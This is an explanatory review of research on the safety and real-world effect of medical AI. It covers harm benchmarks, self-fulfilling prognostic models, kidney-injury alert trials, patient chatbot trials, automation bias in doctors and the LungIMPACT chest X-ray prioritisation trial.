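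For comparison, the team scored an imaginary adviser who recommends doing nothing. This adviser made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. The worst model made such errors in about a third fewer cases, and the best in less than a tenth as many. Doing nothing is a weak comparison, because the patients' doctors had already asked a specialist for help. Estimating end-to-end harm would require comparing the AI's advice with what the doctor would have done while waiting for the specialist's reply, and with the reply itself.

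The benchmark's overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. These weights correspond to the harm assigned to each error in the expected-harm formula, but Wu and colleagues chose them because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models, not as estimates of how bad the errors are. A hospital that gave more weight to severe errors might rank the models differently.

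The percentages also depend on strict marking. The language model that marked the answers agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. But it often counted actions as missing that the answer implied but didn't state, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the results as a measure of what could happen if someone followed the advice as if it were complete, not as a rate of injury to real patients.

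Other researchers have tried to grade harm without doctors. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five language models score 2,849 answers to medical questions for seven kinds of harm. They classified 13.4% of the answers to questions styled after the US medical licensing exam as critical, compared with 2.9% for questions about biomedical research. This is weak evidence about harm to patients because the five models used the scoring scale very differently and one of them had written the answers.

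### Doctors working with the AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study to test whether AI helps doctors give better advice on these cases. They recruited 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The order varied between physicians, and the team marked all 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

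The physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but the gains were modest, and physicians who used AI still scored below the leading models working alone. The gap between plans written with and without AI was larger when the team sorted them by whether the physician had actually used it. That comparison is less reliable because the physicians who chose to use AI may have been more skilled, or may have used it on different kinds of cases.

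In the 222 cases where physicians messaged GPT-5.4, they sent an average of 1.8 messages. They often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and the AI's responses alone, so the physicians had also thought of useful actions that the AI had not mentioned.

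So a model's own score is a poor guide to the score of a doctor who uses it. Part of the loss may be an artefact of the marking, since physicians lose points even when they leave out a minor suggestion to keep a plan short. The study didn't test whether the plans would have made patients healthier. Wu and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which doctors who trust a generally accurate system may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

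### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

In the expected-harm formula, correct answers add no harm. This is a mistake for some models that predict a patient's future, because doctors act on the prediction, which affects whether it comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves.

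One example is an imaginary hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts have advised the hospital to give it to fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

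In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. The model predicts that the first 100 will survive for six months and that the others will not. Radiotherapy does not affect survival in the slow-growing group, but it raises the number of survivors in the fast-growing group from 20 to 40.

| | Before: everyone has radiotherapy | After: only patients with slow-growing tumours have it |
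|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct predictions | 120 of 200 (60%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and each of those deaths turns a wrong prediction into a right one. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model separates two groups, in this case as the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The 2023 preprint by van Amsterdam and colleagues shows that, for a model with only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If survival is the outcome to detect, sensitivity in the example rises from 60/100 to 60/80, and specificity rises from 60/100 to 80/120.

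A model can also help patients while its measured accuracy falls. Suppose the hospital had been treating nobody, then used the same model to offer radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours. Twenty more people would survive, but accuracy would fall from 70% to 60% and the AUC from 0.71 to 0.60. A manager who looked only at accuracy and AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC indicates harm. Their result applies when there are two groups of patients, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the group sizes stay the same.

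| Who had the treatment before | Who has it now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a bad prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a bad prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move further apart. In the radiotherapy example, only the patients with a bad prognosis lost their treatment, so the gap could grow only if those patients did worse. If the hospital had instead been treating no one and then began to treat only the patients with a good prognosis, a growing gap would mean those patients did better.

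A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match what happens. If it gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of survival, about 40 of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed patients' outcomes. Either the treatment didn't change, or it changed only for people on whom it had no effect.

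Checking calibration would have revealed a problem at the imaginary hospital, because the model would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them would survive. A common response to a drop in performance is to update the model with recent data. The updated model would be well calibrated again because it would predict 20% survival, but the hospital would still be withholding a treatment that works.

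The proof does not show how often this happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of treatment effects and found harmful cases without assuming extreme effects. In some of these cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. But they did not study a real hospital. Their model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and assumes doctors always follow the threshold. In practice, a doctor might treat a patient with a fast-growing tumour anyway. The example also leaves out the side effects that untreated patients avoid.

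The risk is still realistic, because some prognostic scores exist to spare patients treatment that seems futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer. They recommend giving the model to randomly selected caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also suggest building models that predict how a patient would do with and without the treatment. With such a model, the hospital would have seen which patients the radiotherapy was helping.

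### Trials of kidney-injury alerts

Hospitals were using computer alerts long before today's AI, and some of those alerts were almost always correct. In acute kidney injury, the kidneys suddenly lose some of their ability to filter the blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and often causes no symptoms, so doctors may overlook it. Many hospitals in the United States and Britain installed software that alerts doctors to the condition.

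Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for this condition on 6,030 patients in six US hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The software applied a simple rule to blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove. For a random half of the patients, a warning popped up when a clinician who could order treatment opened their record. By the standard creatinine definition of acute kidney injury, the software was wrong about only 11 patients, because of laboratory errors.

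The alerts did not improve outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Doctors noticed the alerts, but care changed little. Within a day, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for intravenous fluids, compared with 34.8% in the usual-care group.

In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) died in the alert group and 33 (8.6%) in the usual-care group. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death was 1.58 times as high with alerts (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31). In the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

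It is unclear whether the alerts caused the extra deaths. The team had planned to compare the hospitals but decided to group them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the data. The two non-teaching hospitals together had 765 patients, so a few dozen deaths change the death rate a lot. But the death rate among similar patients in these hospitals two years earlier had also been 8.6%, which suggests that the usual-care group's low rate was not just chance.

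Wilson and colleagues found no cause for the difference after checking extra fluids, drugs, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted doctors from more important problems, or pressured them to act when nothing was needed. They describe the result as a hypothesis for further research. The result still matters for safety because the review boards had let the trial go ahead without patients' consent, assuming that an alert carried minimal risk.

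Later trials tried to make the alerts more useful by telling doctors what to do. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that asked doctors to consider stopping three types of drug that may harm the kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61.1% of those with alerts and 55.9% of those without. In the alert group, 23.1% of patients died, had dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 25.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients taking proton pump inhibitors, a type of stomach drug, did better with alerts, but stopping those drugs explained only about a tenth of the improvement.

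*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Nanjing, China, that sent alerts with general treatment advice to doctors' phones. The effect on care was much larger. In the alert group, 82.6% of patients received new intravenous fluids within two days, compared with 61.8% in the usual-care group, and the share taking anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys fell from 11.0% to 5.0%. But kidney function was no better, and 19.9% of the alert group died in hospital compared with 17.7% of the usual-care group, a difference that again could be due to chance. The trial's software often failed to screen out ineligible patients, and only 2,208 of the 4,536 patients randomised were in the final analysis.

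The doctors in this trial did much of what the alerts recommended, and it didn't help, so the result is hard to blame on ignored alerts. Perhaps the advice was too general for a condition with many causes, or some of the recommended treatments don't work well once the injury has begun.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering a total of 41,837 patients, including these three trials. Alerts made no significant difference to deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Kidney injuries were 9% less likely to get worse with alerts, and the reduction was larger when the alert came with advice on treatment. But the randomised and non-randomised studies gave different results on this outcome, so the non-randomised studies, which are weaker evidence, may account for part of the benefit. Patients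 with alerts were also 16% more likely to have dialysis, some of which may have been needed and some unnecessary.

The combined studies do not show the large rise in deaths that appeared in the two non-teaching hospitals, but an average over many hospitals could hide such a rise. In the 2021 trial itself, the death rate across all six hospitals combined was 8.9% in both the alert group and the usual-care group.

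## What people do with a model's output

In the kidney-injury trials, doctors received alerts that were nearly always correct, and their patients did no better. With a chatbot, the outcome depends even more on the user, who also supplies the input. Someone with a severe headache decides which symptoms to type, reads a reply that may mention several illnesses, and decides what to believe and whether to go to hospital. Information can get lost at each step, and a test that gives the model a complete written case and marks its answer doesn't measure those losses.

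### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much gets lost at each point. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very bad headache at the cinema.

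The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two scenarios. It randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers, which consisted of a course of action and the conditions the participant had considered. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as a success.

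| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario, names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

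The models did worse in conversation partly because participants left out details. The team read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the first message gave only part of the information needed. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

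Participants also lost information between the conversation and their final answer. They kept a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations where the model had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they would have done nearly as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random. The scoring explains some of the drop, because a shorter list has fewer chances to include a relevant condition.

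The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. That choice probably matters more for health than naming the condition, since a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong idea of what they have will still see a doctor. Across all groups, 43.0% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

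The models were also much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions. They chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average, so a participant who followed their advice exactly would still often have done the wrong thing. For Llama 3, the difference on this task between the model alone and its users could be due to chance.

The participants were healthy enough to answer an online survey. A person in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, which people may recognise without help. A chatbot might be more useful to someone with a rare disease.

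### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions, which are easy to mark. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and compared the models' scores with the participants' results in each scenario. The models nearly always scored higher on the exam questions than people using them did in the scenarios, but a high exam score did not mean that people did well in the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% in the scenario.

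The team then replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real participants did. They also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients got the course of action right or all ten got it wrong.

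To test whether the simulation at least showed which scenarios were hard for people, the team fitted a line relating human accuracy to simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rises by one percentage point for every point of simulated accuracy, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated accuracy doesn't predict human accuracy. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are imprecise, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but a close one is unlikely.

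Giving simulated patients cognitive biases may make them more realistic. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on exam cases, ordinary simulated conversations, and conversations with simulated patients who had cognitive biases. Turning the cases into ordinary conversations changed accuracy by 6 percentage points at most, but the biased patients reduced it markedly. Since the study had no human participants, it is unclear whether real patients would cause a similar drop.

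### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Exam-style tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health chatbot on triage, which means judging how urgent a medical problem is. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, the chatbot recommended care that was too slow in 51.6% of emergencies. It was right in 93% of routine cases but only 35.2% of non-urgent ones, where it often suggested unnecessary care. Advisory Board (2026) reported that OpenAI said the study did not reflect typical use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give the chatbot more context.

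*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the test itself, which made the chatbot answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The 51.6% came from 33 of 64 answers. Those 64 answers covered four written cases, each in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's race and gender. Two cases were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, so the figure does not describe emergencies in general.

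In its first experiment, the team wrote its own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care 4 times out of 25, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The multiple-choice format therefore hid an ability that three of the five models had.

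This did not hold more widely in a second experiment, which tested six models on the original study's 60 cases. The models were right 81.8% of the time in the exam format and 78.7% when they answered patient-style messages in free text. They did best, at 84.4%, when they had to answer patient-style messages with a letter. On the four emergency cases, 17% of their answers in the exam format and 50% in free text recommended care that was too slow.

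Much of that 50% depends on how the markers classified the answers. Every free-text answer marked as too slow recommended seeing a doctor the same day, and the marking scheme had no category between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". 60% of the free-text answers made their advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. That may be good advice, but it leaves part of the triage to the patient, and the participants in Bean's study were bad at judging urgency.

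Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Their experiments therefore cast doubt on 51.6% as a general rate for chatbots, but do not show that the product is safe. Neither study included members of the public, so neither measured what people would do after reading the answers.

### Newer models and better-informed users

The models in Bean's trial date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at asking for missing information. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores a model's questions and tool use as well as its diagnosis, found that GPT-5.6-sol asked 90.8% of the questions a case required and Claude Opus 5 asked 89.9%. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, but it completed the required tool use in only 44.1% and met every requirement in 29.4%. A model that asks good questions could recover much of what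 users leave out of their first message, but it may still suggest three illnesses and leave the user to choose the wrong one.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes an early study in which doctors watched every conversation between the chatbot and a patient. The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops among 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

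A trial that repeats Bean's comparison using newer models would be better evidence than another benchmark score. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* compared AI-assisted searches for health information with conventional internet searches in a trial of 6,360 participants, which ended in July 2025.

Medical knowledge seems to help people use a model well. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know which findings to type in, and they can recognise a good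 answer they could not have produced.

Fully trained doctors have less to gain from a model's help and don't always benefit from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so, as in the NOHARM study, the physicians left much of the available help unused.

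Results were better when doctors had to decide how to treat a patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five cases with or without GPT-4. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), an article from the hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that those with GPT-4 did better and spent longer on the cases. The extra time may have contributed to the improvement, and doctors in a busy clinic may not have it.

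### Automation bias

So far, the main problem has been people ignoring good advice. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people follow bad advice even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the team planted serious errors in the recommendations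 for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the differences on the other three were about twice as large.

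The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from physicians losing the benefit of good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Other experiments suggest that bad advice does mislead people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below the baseline. The planted errors in Qazi's trial were also far more common than a good model's errors would be, so the 14 points measure how vulnerable the physicians were and don't estimate how much accuracy they would lose in a clinic.

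Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

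Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors and members of the public deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Members of the public may have little to check a recommendation against. Digital Health Insights reported on an MIT study in which people read medical answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's answers to doctors' answers even when the AI was wrong.

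Warnings about particular answers may help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error, which is probably easier when a researcher has planted it than when all the models tend to make the same mistake.

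Doctors do not always adopt what an AI writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against large-scale copying. This result doesn't show that the doctors would have caught the chatbot's errors, because the notes would also look alike if the doctors had mostly ignored its advice.

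### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to bad advice in ordinary use at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians, could press a button to get advice from GPT-4o on their notes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and compared the original notes, the advice and the final record.

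They judged that the advice included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug. The concern was minor in 78 of these visits and major in 37. The clinician fully adopted the recommendation in 25 visits, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48. So 67 of the 115 recommendations (58%) reached the final record at least in part.

The advice also corrected mistakes. The reviewers had safety concerns about the original notes in 547 visits, and the AI's advice led the clinician to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them, or 22%. According to the study's abstract, all 118 risks were fully removed, but according to the results section, 67 were fully removed and 51 partly. In 362 visits, the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

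Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice (58% versus 22%), but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The team found that most visits with major concerns involved an omission, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would then seem to have adopted the AI's advice, whereas a clinician had to change the plan to benefit from good advice. Some of the 67 cases are therefore human errors that the AI failed to catch, not errors that it introduced.

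Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the 115 recommendations. But the study had no comparison group, and clinicians may have used the tool more for difficult cases, so these counts cannot show whether patients were better or worse off with it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a later randomised trial that compared clinicians with and without the tool.

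The tool's bad advice may be one reason clinicians ignored so much of its good advice. In a separate study at the same clinics, clinicians said they had lost confidence in the tool when it made suggestions that did not fit local conditions, such as a drug they could not get.

### When human review helps

The earlier formula for recovery, p + r(1 − p), assumes that a person who checks a model's work never spoils a correct answer. Bean's participants and the physicians in the 2024 trial show that this is too optimistic. Suppose that a model is right with probability m, that the person keeps a share k of its right answers, and that they replace a share r of its wrong answers with right ones. Then

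final accuracy = m × k + (1 − m) × r.

Review makes the final answers more accurate than the model's own if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, review helps as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than 21% of the right answers. If the model is right 95% of the time and the reviewer still corrects half of its errors, the limit falls to 2.6%. A reviewer who improved an older model's answers may therefore, with the same skill, make a better model's answers worse.

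The table applies the formula to the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. The right-hand column is for a better AI, assuming that radiologists would treat its suggestions in the same way.

| Radiologists | Final accuracy if the AI is right 70% of the time | Final accuracy if the AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 62% | 77% |
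| Moderately experienced | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 71% | 80% |

Only the very experienced radiologists improve on the weaker AI, and only slightly. All three groups do worse than the better AI would alone. In practice, radiologists would probably learn to trust a better AI more, so they would keep more of its right answers and catch fewer of its errors.

A reviewer can lower accuracy and still prevent harm, so this arithmetic doesn't show that hospitals should remove the reviewer. A doctor who rejects several good suggestions about cough medicine but stops one fatal overdose has lowered the accuracy and probably saved a life. Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, and forms a view before seeing the model's answer. It is least likely to help when the reviewer has less relevant knowledge than the model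 and cannot easily check its answers, as with most of the people in Bean's trial.

How the reviewer responds to an error also matters if the AI continues to work on the case. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed patients' cases to AI systems in stages and studied 150 points at which a system made its first error. The systems fixed 24.8% of the errors when told only to reconsider, and 73.6% when told what was wrong and what the right action was. But a new, potentially unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the simple instructions to reconsider, so a doctor who has corrected an AI's plan still needs to check the next version.

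## Clinical trials where an improved step did not change outcomes

After a doctor decides what to do, a patient may still need a scan, an available appointment or a treatment that works. Several large trials have tested software meant to improve an early stage of care and followed patients long enough to see whether they were better off. In the trials below, patients did not measurably benefit.

### Faster reports on chest X-rays

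In England, a chest X-ray is often the first test for lung cancer. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer usually reports on it after the patient has gone home. If it looks suspicious, national guidance recommends a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could speed this up by moving abnormal X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. Their trial, LungIMPACT, ran in five National Health Service (NHS) trusts from July 2023 to December 2024, and they analysed 93,326 X-rays.

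The AI examined every X-ray in the trial. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of how the hospitals introduced the AI, it had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests. On randomly chosen days, the software also alerted the reporting staff when an X-ray looked abnormal. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order but could still see the AI's marks. The trial therefore measured the effect of reordering the queue, and can't show whether the AI made the reports more accurate.

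| Median time from X-ray to | With AI prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Doctors found cancers at similar stages in the two groups.

The time to a CT scan is longer than the time to diagnosis because the two rows cover different people. The team counted the CT scans of 13,347 patients, including scans that doctors ordered much later for unrelated reasons. Only the 558 people with lung cancer had a time to diagnosis. Among CT scans within 14 days of the X-ray, the median wait was 8 days in both groups.

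### Why faster reporting did not shorten the wait

The bottleneck in a pipeline is the stage with the least capacity, and it limits how many patients can get through. If a hospital can report on 60 suspicious X-rays a day, do 10 CT scans and see 12 patients in its cancer clinic, at most 10 patients a day can complete all three stages. Doubling the number of reports would not raise that limit.

A bottleneck can also cancel out time saved at an earlier step. Suppose 10 patients a day need a CT scan, the scanner has 10 slots a day, and 150 patients are already waiting, so a new patient waits 15 days. If AI speeds up the reports that lead to these scans by half a day, five more patients are in the queue at any time, and a new patient waits 15.5 days. Each patient joins the queue half a day sooner but waits half a day longer, so the scan happens on the same day as before.

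Something like this probably happened in LungIMPACT. Only 477 patients had a CT scan within 72 hours of their X-ray, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quotes Woznitza as saying, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". The steps after reporting include telling the patient, booking the CT scan, finding a clinic appointment and holding a specialist meeting.

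The saving was also small compared with the whole wait. Even if every later stage had started 13 hours sooner, the median time to diagnosis would have fallen from 46 days to about 45.5. The team had planned the trial to detect a reduction of 10 days.

*Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, an earlier trial by Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), had given reason to hope for a larger effect. Radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 days with routine reporting. If routine reports took about two days, as they did in LungIMPACT, faster reporting can't directly account for a 31-day difference. Most of it presumably came from later steps, such as the same-day scans. The 2022 trial included only 49 people with cancer, so the true difference may be much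 smaller or larger.

Woznitza and colleagues considered requiring an immediate human review of every X-ray that the AI flagged, but decided against it because the trial would then have tested a change in the pathway as well as the AI. Their decision made the result easier to interpret but less useful to a hospital willing to change both. They now suggest a combination that LungIMPACT did not test, in which an AI alert leads to an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, to a set of follow-up tests.

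The AI may also have detected some cancers that people missed. In 53 of the 558 patients with cancer, the AI had flagged the X-ray as abnormal but the human report had called it normal. The median time to diagnosis for these 53 was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had called the X-ray abnormal. But acting on every such flag would lead to unnecessary follow-up. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action in 21,511 of them (81%). The paper's abstract puts the share of disagreements that needed action at 23.9% rather than 19%, but that figure seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

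### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Penda Health's 16 clinics in Nairobi, the same clinics where physicians had studied harmful AI advice. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Officers no longer had to press a button to ask for advice. Instead, GPT-4o checked their notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

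A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

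Even so, the officers' written plans improved. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Ratings of the diagnoses and of the notes improved by similar amounts.

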